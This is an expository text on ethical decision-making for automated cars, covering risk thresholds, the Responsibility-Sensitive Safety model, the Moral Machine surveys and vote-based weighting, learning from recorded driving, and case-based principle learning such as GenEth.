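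Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, argues that if a decision-maker ignores possibilities below a certain probability, the result depends on how they divide up the possibilities. For example, a planner that ignores collisions with a probability below 1 percent would respond to a 1.6 percent chance of hitting a cyclist, but it would ignore the same danger if the software listed it as a 0.8 percent chance of hitting the cyclist with the bumper and a 0.8 percent chance of doing so with the mirror.

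### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The best-known rule system for automated cars also uses a threshold, a minimum safe distance. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed it at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance technology. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, turns five common-sense rules into mathematics:

1. Do not hit anyone from behind.
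2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Do not insist on the right of way when others fail to give it.
4. Be careful where visibility is poor.
5. Avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

For a car following another in the same direction, the minimum safe distance is

d = v_r · ρ + ½ · a · ρ² + (v_r + a · ρ)² / (2 · b_min) − v_f² / (2 · b_max)

or zero if this comes out negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes that the front car suddenly brakes at up to b_max. The rear car may accelerate at up to a during its response time, and then brakes at no less than b_min. The first two terms are the distance that the rear car covers before it reacts, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance.

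If both cars travel at 20 metres per second, with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b_min = 4 and b_max = 8 metres per second squared, the safe distance is 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 metres. If the gap falls below this, the rear car must brake as the formula assumes, starting after the response time and continuing until the gap is safe again.

The proof that this prevents rear-end collisions starts from the moment the gap becomes unsafe, which must happen before the rear car can hit the front car. If the rear car responds correctly from that moment, it either restores a safe gap or stops without a collision. The same reasoning applies each time the gap becomes unsafe again. In traffic, the car calculates the highest acceleration allowed in relation to each vehicle and uses the lowest value, so the requirements never conflict. If everyone followed the rules and the assumptions held, there would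 be no accidents.

The assumptions involve a trade-off between safety and progress. If the front car can brake harder than b_max, the proof no longer holds. A higher b_max makes this less likely but increases the gap. With an infinite value, the distance in the example rises to about 65 metres, the same as for a stationary front car. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes RSS as an obligation to avoid aggressive driving and a permission to drive assertively, and notes that the line between aggressive and assertive driving depends on what a society accepts. It translates the rules into deontic logic, the logic of obligations and permissions, so that developers can work out what follows from them.

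RSS aims to ensure that a car never causes an accident, but the car can still be in one. A car boxed in on a motorway, for example, cannot prevent its neighbours from driving into it. *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (2020) also argues that even perfectly functioning automated vehicles will crash. RSS gives little guidance once a crash is certain, because Rule 5 applies only if the car can avoid the accident without causing another. If a truck is about to hit the car and the driver can only choose between an impact at the front and one at the side, where a child is sitting, both options may be blameless. RSS has no harm scores or ranking of people with which to compare them.

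### Absolute rules when nobody can be certain

Many moral rules, such as "never kill an innocent person", concern acts whose results are known. Jackson and Smith ask how such a rule applies when the result is uncertain in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006). In their example, a skier is endangering several people's lives, and the only way to save them is to kill the skier, who may or may not be creating the threat on purpose.

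A rule against any chance of killing an innocent person would ban driving, while one that applies only when death is certain would hardly ever apply. A compromise is to set a threshold, such as a rule that forbids any act with more than a 5 percent chance of killing an innocent person but allows lesser risks when the benefit is large enough. Suppose an automated ambulance drives through two red lights on the way to hospital, with a 3 percent chance of killing a pedestrian at each crossing. The rule allows each crossing on its own. But if the risks are independent, the chance of at least one death is 1 − 0.97², or 5.9 percent, so the rule forbids driving through both lights.

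Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, shows that the problem affects any strict priority, not just bans on killing. He appeals to a plausible principle that a threshold violates: if each of two acts is right whether or not you do the other, it is right to do both.

A defender of thresholds can apply the limit to the whole sequence, so that the ambulance may run one red light but not both. Huemer replies that this makes almost any large system impermissible. He gives the example of a court system that convicts only when the chance of innocence is a thousandth of the limit. With a 5 percent limit, that chance is 1 in 20,000, but a million such convictions could still include about 50 innocent people. Likewise, a fleet of cars with a one-in-a-million chance of killing someone on each trip would exceed a 5 percent limit after about 51,300 trips. The limit would then forbid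 the next car's trip because of the trips other cars had already made.

Another reply is to limit the risk to each person. The ambulance endangers different pedestrians at the two crossings, so nobody's risk exceeds 3 percent. This fits the idea that people have individual rights, but Huemer gives a damaging counterexample. In it, the limit is 10 percent, and a soldier can end a war either by shooting one man who has a 10.1 percent chance of being innocent or by letting a computer pick one of ten cities at random and killing its million innocent inhabitants. The rule forbids the shot but allows the attack, because each inhabitant's chance of dying is 10 percent. A failing drone could meet a 5 percent limit in the same way, by choosing at random which of 25 crowds to fall on.

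Some philosophers instead forbid only intentional killing, which would exempt most risks in traffic. Huemer answers that people who accept this rule usually allow intentional harm to attackers, so they still need to know how certain one must be that the target is an attacker. This question would arise for every target of an autonomous weapon.

Martin Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, traces the problem to the concept of risk. We can consider how abnormal a harm would be as well as how probable it is. If a death at either crossing would need an unusual explanation, such as a failed sensor, then a death somewhere on the route would need one too. Two acceptable risks therefore need not combine into an unacceptable one. In a large fleet, however, unusual failures are bound to happen, and designers still need probabilities to tell whether to expect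 one death a year or a hundred.

Huemer recommends giving up strict priority. If a violation that is sure to happen has weight W, one with probability p has weight p · W. The two crossings then count for 0.03 · W each, and the total rises smoothly as risks accumulate. W can be large enough that only an extreme benefit outweighs it. This approach also satisfies continuity, the axiom behind Keeling's criticism of maximin. *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives a version of the axiom on which a forbidden act should stay forbidden if the probabilities change very slightly. A 5 percent threshold violates this because it forbids an act with a 5.01 percent risk and allows one with a 4.99 percent risk.

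The objection is strong against someone who thinks that killing is absolutely wrong and that risking it becomes wrong at a 5 percent chance, but weaker against a regulator who uses the limit as a practical safeguard. A speed limit is also an exact cutoff, even though people don't think driving at 51 km/h differs morally from driving at 49. The regulator can set a limit for each trajectory and separately check how much risk the fleet creates in a year.

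### What rules still offer

A car that follows a short ranking of rules is easy to predict. Under Gerdes and Thornton's rules, a cyclist can know that a car will not steer towards them to avoid another vehicle, as long as the ranking is strict. Cars become harder to predict as rules are added, and hardly anyone on the road could anticipate the combined effect of 200 rules. Geisslinger and colleagues say rule-based systems are easy to explain, but object that developers need a rule for every unusual case in advance and that the rules can conflict. They also warn that a car might do something dangerous to comply with a strict rule.

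Rules are also easier to check. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate that human drivers have a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal accident per hour. To show by road testing that a car is a thousand times safer, a manufacturer would need about 30 billion miles of driving, and would have to start again after every change to the planning software. A proof avoids this testing for the parts of the system it covers. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a program that checks mathematical proofs to verify that RSS prevents collisions along the direction of travel, then converted the verified model into code while preserving the proof. The proof does not cover sensor errors, such as failing to detect the car in front. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model's logic, cites extensions that allow for uncertain perception.

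Minimum distances and similar rules fit the way courts judge drivers. RSS is an interpretation of the duty of care, the legal requirement to take reasonable care when one's actions could harm others. After a crash, an investigator can take the speeds from the car's log, calculate the minimum distance and check whether the car kept it. With a cost function, the investigator would also have to decide whether the weights were reasonable. But a car that has kept every rule may still be left with two lawful trajectories, one that injures a cyclist and one that injures its passenger. To choose between them, it needs either a ranking of people or weights for the risks to them.

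## Weights learned from people's choices and driving

Instead of choosing weights themselves, designers can ask people what a car should do and fit weights to the answers, or they can train a program to copy recorded human driving. A language model's training text also shapes its answers about whom a car should protect.

### The Moral Machine

The largest collection of stated choices comes from the Moral Machine, a website that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology opened in June 2016. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. In each dilemma, an automated car must kill one of two groups of one to five characters, and visitors click on the outcome they prefer.

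A session has 13 dilemmas. One is entirely random, and the other 12 cover each of six contrasts twice: men and women, young and old, fit and unfit, high and low social status, more and fewer characters, and humans and pets. The website also varies which group dies if the car stays on course, whether one group is inside the car, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. Because these features vary independently, the researchers could estimate the effect of each one averaged over the others.

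Visitors most strongly preferred to spare humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They were 49 percentage points more likely to spare young characters than old ones. They moderately preferred to spare people crossing legally, and only weakly preferred to spare pedestrians over passengers. They also tended to spare women, fit people and people of high status.

Awad and colleagues sorted the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents into three clusters with similar answers. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe, the Eastern cluster includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some territories with French ties. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. A car with regional weights would have to change them when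 it drove from Germany into France. People in poorer countries with weaker legal institutions were more tolerant of pedestrians who cross illegally, so giving less weight to pedestrians at fault, based on German answers, might seem unfair elsewhere.

Differences between individuals mattered less. Among the 492,921 visitors who gave personal details, no split by age, gender, education, income, politics or religion reversed any of the nine preferences. But the visitors chose to take part, and Awad and colleagues think they are probably more like internet users interested in driverless cars than like whole populations. In the dilemmas, the car also identifies everyone correctly and every death is certain. Awad and colleagues accept that this is unrealistic and warn policymakers not to treat the results as conclusive evidence of what a society wants.

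### When people can choose equal treatment

Moral Machine visitors could not answer that the car should ignore a person's age or gender. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) tested how much this affects people's answers, using 2,352 participants from the United States and Britain. About half had to choose which group to save, while the others could also choose to treat both groups equally. Of those forced to choose between men and women, 87.7 percent saved the women, but 97.9 percent of those who could choose equal treatment did so.

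The Moral Machine team replied that the wording made equal treatment too attractive, because the other two options mentioned killing and it did not. They argued that the equal-treatment option could just as accurately have said that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". In a second study, Bigman and Gray reworded that option so that the car decided whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Support for equality fell by at least 16 percentage points on half of the questions, but 92.6 percent still wanted the car to ignore gender and 84.7 percent wanted it to ignore status. However, 53.1 percent wanted the car to consider fault by sparing people who obeyed the law.

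The Moral Machine team also had answers from 585,531 visitors who could use a slider to set the importance of each feature, with equal treatment in the middle. Most results matched those from the dilemmas, including a strong preference for the young. The exception was status. Visitors had favoured high-status characters in the dilemmas but moved the slider to equal treatment. Each slider started at the website's estimate of that visitor's preference, which may have kept some answers close to the earlier ones.

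The results from both methods therefore support ignoring gender, fitness and status, but they differ on age. About 80 percent of participants in the first study by Bigman and Gray chose to treat children and old people equally, while the slider responses favoured children. A designer who used only one of these surveys could reach a different conclusion about age depending on which one it was, and age is the feature on which public opinion and German law are most likely to conflict.

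### A share of answers is not a weight

A difference of 49 percentage points means that visitors spared the young in about three out of four dilemmas between young and old. It does not mean that they value a young person's life three times as highly. Suppose 75 of 100 respondents give a child's risk 1 percent more weight than an old person's, and the other 25 do the reverse. When everything else is equal, 75 percent will spare the child. The same share would spare the child if the first group gave the child's risk ten times the weight, but a planner would drive very differently with that weight than with a 1 percent difference.

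We can only tell how large a weight is when people have to give something up, for example when they choose between one child and two old people. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, make the same point about a study of kidney patients. If people prefer a young patient to an old one with a probability of 0.9, that doesn't mean the young patient is worth nine times as much to society.

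### A vote before the emergency

Noothigattu and colleagues used the Moral Machine's data to build a system that decides new cases. It works in four steps:

1. Voters compare pairs of outcomes, each described by features such as the number and age of the victims.
2. The software fits a set of weights θ to each voter's answers. An outcome with features x gets the score θ · x, the sum of the features multiplied by their weights. The probability that the voter prefers x to y is Φ(θ · x − θ · y), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.
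3. The software combines the voters' models into one by averaging their weights.
4. In an emergency, the car scores each available outcome with the average weights and picks the highest.

The last step applies only when the car has no technical way to avoid the dilemma and the law does not settle it. The data covered 18,254,285 comparisons by 1,303,778 voters, or about 14 each, while Noothigattu and colleagues suggest a few dozen. Fourteen answers give little information about how one person would weigh 20 kinds of character, but many of the errors should cancel out when averaged over a million people.

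The result of averaging also depends on the size of each person's weights. In an invented example with three voters, Anna gives −6 for killing a child and −1 for killing an adult, while Ben and Carla give −1 for either. The averages are about −2.7 for a child and −1 for an adult. If the car must kill one child or two adults, the scores are −2.7 and −2, so it kills the two adults, although Ben and Carla would both spare them. If the software first scales each voter's weights to the same overall size, so that nobody gains influence by using larger numbers, the averages become −0.80 and −0.53. The scores are then −0.80 and −1.05, and the car kills the child.

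Noothigattu and colleagues prove that most common voting rules would select the outcome with the highest average score, so designers do not have to choose between rules. But the theorem applies to votes in the combined model, and in the first version of the example, a majority of the actual voters would have rejected the winning outcome.

### How minorities fare

In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) study how averaging people's weights affects a minority. In their model, everyone in a group has the same weights, and every set of weights has the same overall size. The angle between two groups' weights measures how much they disagree, from 0 degrees, where they agree on every case, to 180 degrees, where they disagree on every case. If one group cares only about the number of victims and the other only about who was crossing legally, the angle is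 90 degrees.

The table gives results from their model for three minority sizes. Each figure is the percentage of disputed cases that the minority wins when everyone reports their weights honestly and the cases are spread evenly over all directions.

| Minority's share of the population | Angle of 60° | Angle of 90° | Angle of 150° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 7% | 2% |
| 30% | 28% | 26% | 13% |
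| 40% | 39% | 37% | 26% |

The minority always wins a smaller share of cases than its share of the population, and the gap grows as the groups disagree more. The minority still does better than it would under a majority vote on each case, which it would always lose. A lottery that picks one person's weights at random would give each group exactly its share, but two cars in the same situation could then act on opposite principles.

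Exaggeration makes the result worse. If the two groups' weights are 90 degrees apart, a majority of 70 percent could report weights about 25 degrees beyond its real view, away from the minority, and the average would then match that real view. Feffer and colleagues show that the majority wins every dispute whenever the two groups settle into a stable pattern of such reporting. A single visitor to a survey of millions has little reason to exaggerate, but a car maker or a campaign group could organise many people to do so.

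### Placing a car between two others

The Moral Machine tests choices between certain deaths, but most of a planner's choices are between small risks. Krügel and Uhl studied choices between risks with a representative sample in Germany. Each participant saw a drawing of an automated car between two other road users and could move the car sideways in 99 steps. Red bars showed the probability of a collision with each road user, which rose exponentially as the car moved from the middle toward that road user. The overall chance of a collision was lowest in the middle, and any collision would kill everyone involved.

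The researchers used 29 situations. They varied the number of people in the other vehicles from one to five, replaced one car with a cyclist in some situations, and asked some participants to imagine themselves inside the automated car. Each participant judged one situation.

With one person on each side, participants left the car almost exactly in the middle. With unequal numbers, they moved it towards the vehicle with fewer people, accepting a higher overall chance of a collision to reduce the danger to the larger group. The researchers' regression estimates that going from equal numbers to five people against one moved the car about 9 steps farther from the fuller vehicle. In a follow-up test, the researchers asked 51 participants where a collision was least likely, and the average answer was the middle, which suggests that people did not move the car because they misunderstood the risk.

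Cyclists received slightly more space than a car with one person in it, but with one person on each side the difference was not statistically significant at the 5 percent level. Every collision was fatal, so the difference cannot reflect the cyclist's greater chance of injury. Krügel and Uhl suggest that cyclists may deserve the extra space because they endanger others less, which is also Berkey's reason for protecting them.

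Participants who imagined themselves in the automated car gave nearly the same answers as those who did not, but in the 2016 surveys of car buyers, people preferred to ride in cars that protected their passengers. Krügel and Uhl attribute the difference to the size of the sacrifice, just as someone is more willing to enter a burning building to save a child if they are likely to survive. This is plausible and suggests that opposition to impartial cars may be weaker in ordinary traffic than surveys about certain death imply. But real buyers may be less generous than these participants, who took no actual risk.

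The sample was also less representative than it first appears, because only 1,807 of the 4,104 people answered both control questions correctly and stayed in the study. Those who failed may think differently about risk, and the car's weights affect their safety too. Since every collision was fatal, the experiment does not show how people would weigh a likely bruise against an unlikely death. Geisslinger's later survey varied both probability and harm, but its sample was small and mostly male.

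Even a clear preference for a position does not give a planner its weight. Suppose that moving the car s steps from the middle multiplies the chance of hitting the nearer vehicle by e^(ks) and the chance of hitting the other by e^(−ks). A planner that minimises weighted risk will choose this position if the other vehicle's risk has a relative weight of

W = e^(2ks)

With s = 9.3 and k = 0.05, five people count about 2.5 times as much as one, and with k = 0.1 they count about 6.4 times as much. The same answers can therefore mean that participants cared too little or too much about the number of people, depending on how they understood the red bars. A survey meant to set weights would have to show the probabilities as numbers and check that participants understood them.

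### Why an opinion is not a justification

Critics object that surveys of what people think a car should do cannot show what it should do. Peterson (2024), in *Embedding Ethics Into Artificial Intelligence*, criticises researchers who test a program's moral decisions by comparing them with survey answers. A match shows only that the program agrees with the respondents, who may be wrong. LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, objects to using dilemmas as benchmarks. He notes that Awad described the Moral Machine as purely descriptive, although some of its researchers helped develop the voting system.

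Noothigattu and colleagues argue that philosophers have disagreed about moral principles for centuries, so a program has no agreed standard to follow and society's opinion is the best approximation. They also cite the view that combining many people's judgments cancels out individual moral mistakes. This works when people err in different directions, but not when most of them share a prejudice.

*Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) gives race as an example of a feature that designers must decide whether to include. A survey that asked about race might reveal a bias, and a car with the resulting weights would act on it. Leaving race out, as the Moral Machine did, is itself an ethical choice, and the designers cannot derive that choice from the survey. The same is true of every other feature they decide to include.

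The voting system cannot be defended as a way of maximising total welfare if respondents were not thinking about welfare when they answered. A visitor may spare a doctor because they expect the doctor to save others or simply because they admire doctors, and the recorded choice does not show which.

A majority can also want something that violates other people's rights. Germany's Road Traffic Act, for example, forbids weighing lives by age, even if a survey finds that most people want to spare the young. Awad and colleagues argue that policymakers need to know where the public disagrees, because people may refuse to buy or tolerate cars whose choices offend them, but they do not claim that policymakers must follow the public. The risk of rejection is a good reason to run the surveys, but not to use the answers as a planner's weights.

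### Public opinion as one of several tests

Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair, who criticised the Munich planner for mixing moral theories, think public opinion should count but not decide alone. In their book *Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* (2025), reviewed by Hölzer (2025) in *Enter Technico*, they argue that morality lies neither in academic theory alone nor in whatever most people think, and that a moral theory meant to guide practice must make sense to the people who have to follow it.

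Paulo and Kirchmair adopt a method called Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice, which three other philosophers published in 2021. Researchers first remove distortions caused by bias or poor survey design, for instance by offering respondents an option for equal treatment. They then compare the remaining preferences with the main moral theories. The better a policy fits both, the more support it has. Paulo and Kirchmair add human rights as a tie-breaker for unclear cases.

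Their example is age. Participants in the Moral Machine experiment favoured sparing the young, while most participants in Bigman and Gray's study preferred to treat people of all ages equally. Moral theories disagree too. Kant's ethics forbids distinctions by personal features, but a utilitarian may count the years a young person has left. They therefore rely on the right to equal treatment, which rules out using age.

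In their book, Paulo and Kirchmair consider the preference for saving the larger group perhaps their most important finding. They report that 81.6 percent of participants in Bigman and Gray's study kept this preference even when they could choose equality, which only 17.9 percent did. Hölzer suspects that they have swapped the two percentages, but the published article supports the book's version. The Moral Machine team's reply describes group size as the only question in the first study on which equality was not the most frequent answer. For the second study, Bigman and Gray name only lawfulness as a substantial change, although a reversal on group size would have been a much larger one.

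Hölzer's other objections are stronger. The method does not specify how much public support can make up for a poor fit with moral theory, so two committees could apply it to the same evidence and reach different policies. Human rights may also repeat what a moral theory already contributes. In the age example, Kant's ethics and the right to equality both rule out distinguishing by age. Human rights can also exclude a policy without showing which of the remaining ones is best.

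Hölzer, who works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz but wrote the review as a doctoral student, also wants surveys to cover only things a car can detect. This would rule out age, gender and status. It also affects the lane-position experiment, because a planner often cannot detect how many people are in another car. He thinks cars should brake by default until they can estimate the risk of swerving well enough. UN Regulation 157 takes a similar approach, allowing an evasive manoeuvre only if it is at least as safe as braking, both for the occupants and for other road users. Braking by default would remove many of the choices in the Moral Machine, but not the choice of lane position.

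### Driving learned from recordings

A developer can skip the survey and train a program on recordings of human driving. In an end-to-end system, one neural network takes in sensor data and produces a trajectory or steering commands. The simplest form of training compares the program's path with the driver's and reduces the error

L = Σ (y_program − y_driver)²

where y is the position at each moment and the sum runs over all the recordings. The formula contains no risk, no harm score and no weight for a cyclist. If the drivers in the recordings left cyclists more room when nothing was coming the other way, the program learns to do the same, and with it the trade-off between the cyclist and oncoming traffic.

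A program trained on recorded driving also copies drivers' bad habits. Developers can remove recordings of careless drivers, but their judgment of who was careless then affects the weights that the program learns. Averaging can also produce behaviour that no driver showed. If half the drivers passed an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the path with the smallest squared error goes straight into it. Developers therefore need a training method that keeps the two options separate.

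The learned weights are implicit in how the car behaves, so an outside observer has to infer them by testing. A tester could run the car through pairs of simulated scenes that differ in only one respect, such as whether a cyclist or a motorcyclist is on the right, and compare its position. This takes much more data with recordings from real roads, where no two scenes match. If passing distances vary with a standard deviation of 25 centimetres, a tester needs about 400 scenes of each kind for an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 5 centimetres. The tester would have to repeat this for every comparison, and again after each retraining.

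A difference in distance still does not isolate the moral weight. Suppose the tester finds that the car behaves as if a cyclist's weighted risk were 0.01. This could come from a collision probability of 0.02, a harm score of 0.5 and a weight of 1, or from a probability of 0.01, the same harm score and a weight of 2. The first car predicts more swerving by cyclists, while the second gives more weight to harming them. Only the second car would keep the same extra distance from a cyclist who is standing still.

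Everyday driving is also a poor guide to what such a car will do in an emergency. Recordings contain very few crashes, so a program that copies them has almost no examples of choosing between two people. Its behavior in the tunnel case depends on how the network extends patterns from ordinary streets. Li and Okhrin's program also learned by training, but testers can compare its driving with its written risk cost.

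Some unequal treatment comes from the technology, even when nobody wants it. According to Hölzer, sensors detect small people such as children less easily, training data may contain too few examples of some groups, and developers may optimise for average performance and neglect rare cases. An average test score can hide all of these problems, so testers need separate results for groups such as children or people with darker skin. Hölzer adds that testing a learned system requires a precise definition of acceptable behaviour, which nobody has yet supplied. A regulator could start with a partial definition, such as a maximum difference in detection rates between adults and children.

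### Language models as a source of weights

A language model learns to continue text, so its answers about driving dilemmas reflect what people have written about such cases and any later training by its developer. Testers can give it Moral Machine dilemmas and estimate its preferences as they would for human visitors.

The results need to be interpreted even more carefully than human answers. A model that spares the young in 100 percent of the dilemmas may give them only slightly more weight but apply it consistently, so the figure does not by itself show a stronger preference than the visitors' 75 percent. To find the size of the weight, the tester has to vary the numbers of people or the probabilities until the answer changes. If the model spares one child over two adults but not over three, it gives a child between two and three times an adult's weight, at least with that wording.

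The wording of a question affects the model's answer because the model learned from people whose own answers change with wording. It may recommend ignoring age when asked for a principle, since Germany's ethical rules are part of the published debate, but still choose to save the child in a forced choice. A tester should therefore ask both kinds of question and include equal treatment as an option.

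A model's written answer also does not show how a car would drive with that model in its planner. A written scenario identifies the figure on the left as a child, but on the road the car's software first has to recognise the child. To find the weights of the whole car, a tester has to measure its trajectories, as with a program that learned from recordings.

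## Principles drawn from settled cases

In case-based moral reasoning, people start from cases on which competent judges agree, identify the features that made one option better, and decide a new case by its similarity to the settled ones. Surveys, by contrast, also collect answers to questions on which people are deeply divided.

Suppose everyone agrees that a car should run over a cardboard box rather than swerve into a cyclist, and that it should cross a solid line to avoid a child if the other lane is empty. Now suppose a dog runs in front of a car that has a cyclist beside it. The dog can suffer, like the child, but swerving would endanger a person to spare something that isn't a person, as it would with the box, so the car should not swerve. If there were no cyclist and the other lane were empty, the situation would be closer to the child's, and the car could cross the line. This reasoning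 doesn't require a harm score for dogs or a complete ranking of rules.

Theologians and lawyers of the 14th to 17th centuries called this method casuistry, according to *Case Repositories* (2023), which proposes it for guiding AI systems. Common-law judges similarly follow earlier decisions unless they can point to a relevant difference, and general principles emerge from the decisions over time. Modern scholars rejected casuistry partly because a clever reasoner can usually find a precedent for what they already want to do. A car maker that chose its own precedents could do the same.

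### Comparing cases without a verdict

*Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) describes two programs by Bruce McLaren that help people compare cases but leave the judgment to them. Truth-Teller takes two cases in which someone must decide whether to tell the truth and lists their similarities and differences, along with the reasons for and against telling the truth in each. SIROCCO takes a problem in engineering ethics and finds the relevant principles in the code of the National Society of Professional Engineers, along with relevant past cases. Many of these cases come from the society's seven-member ethics board, which the society created in 1954 and which has a collection of more than 650 opinions.

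In *Computational Models of Ethical Reasoning* (2011), McLaren notes that ethical principles are too abstract for a program to apply easily by formal deduction. Past decisions help because they show what a phrase such as "public safety" has meant in practice.

Newer work uses language models to prepare the cases. A forthcoming chapter, *Component-Aware Case Retrieval for Professional Ethics with Ontology-Constrained LLM Extraction* (2027), describes ProEthica, which searches for precedents by components of a case, such as people's roles and obligations. The usual alternative is to compare embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, but the resulting similarity score does not show which aspects of two cases are alike. *A case-based methodology for computational support of professional ethics evaluation* reports that searching by components was more likely than searching by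 embeddings to find the precedents that ethics boards had cited.

Such tools could help designers before a car is on the road, or investigators after a crash, but the planner must choose an action before a person could read the precedents.

### How GenEth learns a principle

Anderson and Anderson (2014), in *GenEth*, turn settled cases into a principle that a machine can apply by itself. In their driving example, they consider whether a car's automated system should take control from a human driver. They use five duties: preventing collisions, staying in lane, respecting the driver's autonomy, keeping to the speed limit and preventing imminent harm to people.

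Each option gets a whole number for each duty, positive if the option satisfies the duty and negative if it violates it. Ethicists then agree on which option is better, and the program subtracts the worse option's numbers from the better one's. The numbers in the table follow the order of the duties above.

| Case | Take control | Leave it to the driver | Better option | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
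| 1. Driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object | (1, −1, −1, 0, 0) | (1, −1, 1, 0, 0) | Leave | (0, 0, 2, 0, 0) |
| 2. Driver weaves in and out of the lane with nothing ahead | (1, 1, −1, 0, 0) | (1, −1, 1, 0, 0) | Take | (0, 2, −2, 0, 0) |
| 3. Driver speeds to get a passenger to hospital | (0, 0, −1, 1, −1) | (0, 0, 1, −1, 1) | Leave | (0, 0, 2, −2, 2) |
| 4. Driver brakes for a hay bale with a vehicle close behind | (−1, 0, −1, 0, 2) | (−2, 0, 1, 0, −2) | Take | (1, 0, −2, 0, 4) |
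| 5. Driver greatly exceeds the speed limit for no apparent reason | (0, 0, −1, 2, 0) | (0, 0, 1, −2, 0) | Take | (0, 0, −2, 4, 0) |
| 6. Driver is not braking for a person ahead | (0, 0, −1, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1, 0, −1) | Take | (0, 0, −2, 0, 2) |

The program learns from these differences by inductive logic programming, a technique that searches for a logical rule covering every positive example and no negative one. Each difference in the table is a positive example, and reversing its signs gives a negative example. The search has four steps:

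1. Start with a rule that accepts every comparison, by setting the minimum difference for each duty as low as possible.
2. Raise the minimums until the rule no longer accepts any negative example.
3. If the rule now rejects a positive example as well, add an alternative clause for that example and raise its minimums in the same way.
4. Stop when the clauses together accept all the positive examples and none of the negative ones.

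With only case 1, the program needs a single condition, a difference in autonomy of at least −1. This condition accepts the 2 in the table and rejects its reverse, −2. In case 2, taking control is right even though the difference in autonomy is −2, so the program adds a clause about staying in lane. The rule already gives the right answer in case 3, so it stays the same.

After all six cases, one option is preferable to another if it meets at least one of these clauses:

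- **Lane:** the difference is at least 1.
- **Collision:** the difference is at least 1.
- **Harm:** the difference is at least 1.
- **Speed:** the difference is at least 1, and the difference for preventing harm is at least −1.
- **No large loss:** the differences for lane, autonomy, speed and preventing harm are all at least −1.

The speed clause gives the right answer in both speeding cases. The system takes control from the reckless driver in case 5. In case 3, taking control would improve compliance with the speed limit by 2 but worsen harm prevention by 2, so the clause does not apply.

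A machine can choose among more than two options by comparing them in pairs. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) describes a later version that chose among six actions for a simulated care robot, including reminding a patient to take medication and charging its battery. The program can explain a choice by showing how two options compare on each duty and citing the clause that decided between them. A critic can also trace each clause to the cases behind it and dispute a particular case instead of a weight.

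### The test against ethicists

Anderson and Anderson compared the program's choices with those of five ethicists on 28 questions about medication reminders, patients who refuse treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. The ethicists agreed with the program in 123 of 140 answers, or 88 percent, and a majority agreed with it on every question. One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed every time. The other four agreed in 95 of 112 answers, or 85 percent.

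About 60 percent of the questions were cases the program had learned from, so the test mostly shows that other ethicists accept the original labels. The driving part contained all six training cases and two new ones, about a driver slightly over the speed limit and a driver who brakes for a hay bale. Anderson and Anderson think that rewording the questions to emphasize the ethically relevant features would raise agreement. It might, but it would also direct the ethicists' attention to the features the program already uses.

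### Small integers instead of a sum

With GenEth, someone still has to decide whether ignoring a speeding driver violates a duty by 1 or by 2, just as someone has to choose the weights in a cost function. But the program compares each duty with a learned minimum instead of adding everything up. Under the harm clause, for instance, an option that is one point better at preventing harm is preferable, however much worse it is for lane keeping or speed.

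Fixed weights are enough for the driving example, although Anderson and Anderson say they proved in earlier work that such weights cannot capture the relationships between duties. With weights of 1, 2, 1, 1 and 2 for the five duties, the better option scores 2 to 7 points higher in all six cases. In these cases, the learned clauses explain choices better than fixed weights do, but they don't produce better choices.

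The clauses can also give inconsistent rankings. Suppose options A, B and C score 0, −1 and −2 for preventing harm and are otherwise identical. The harm clause makes A preferable to B, but the clause that allows small losses also makes B preferable to A, so the program treats them as equally good. The same is true of B and C. But A ranks above C, because a loss of 2 is too large for the second clause to allow. The program could therefore select B, which is more harmful than A and better in no respect. A weighted sum that gives preventing harm any positive weight would select A.

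### Choosing the cases

GenEth looks for the most general principle that fits its cases, so a missing case can have a large effect. Suppose a driver steers into a hay bale to avoid a pedestrian, and if the car took control, it would miss the bale but hit the pedestrian. As in case 6, hitting a person counts as harm, not as collision. Taking control satisfies the collision clause and leaving the driver alone satisfies the harm clause, so the program rates the two options as equally good. The German Ethics Commission's rule that people come before property would favor leaving the driver alone.

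If ethicists added the case, the program would have to narrow or drop the collision clause. Anderson and Anderson expect more cases to refine the principle in this way. A weighted sum has the same problem, because a weight of 10 on preventing collisions also fits the six cases but would make the car hit the pedestrian.

A principle can also extend too far beyond the case it was drawn from. The ethicists considered a driver far over the speed limit, where the difference is 4, but the learned minimum difference is only 1. If slight speeding scores 1 point, as speeding does in case 3, the system also takes control from a driver barely over the limit.

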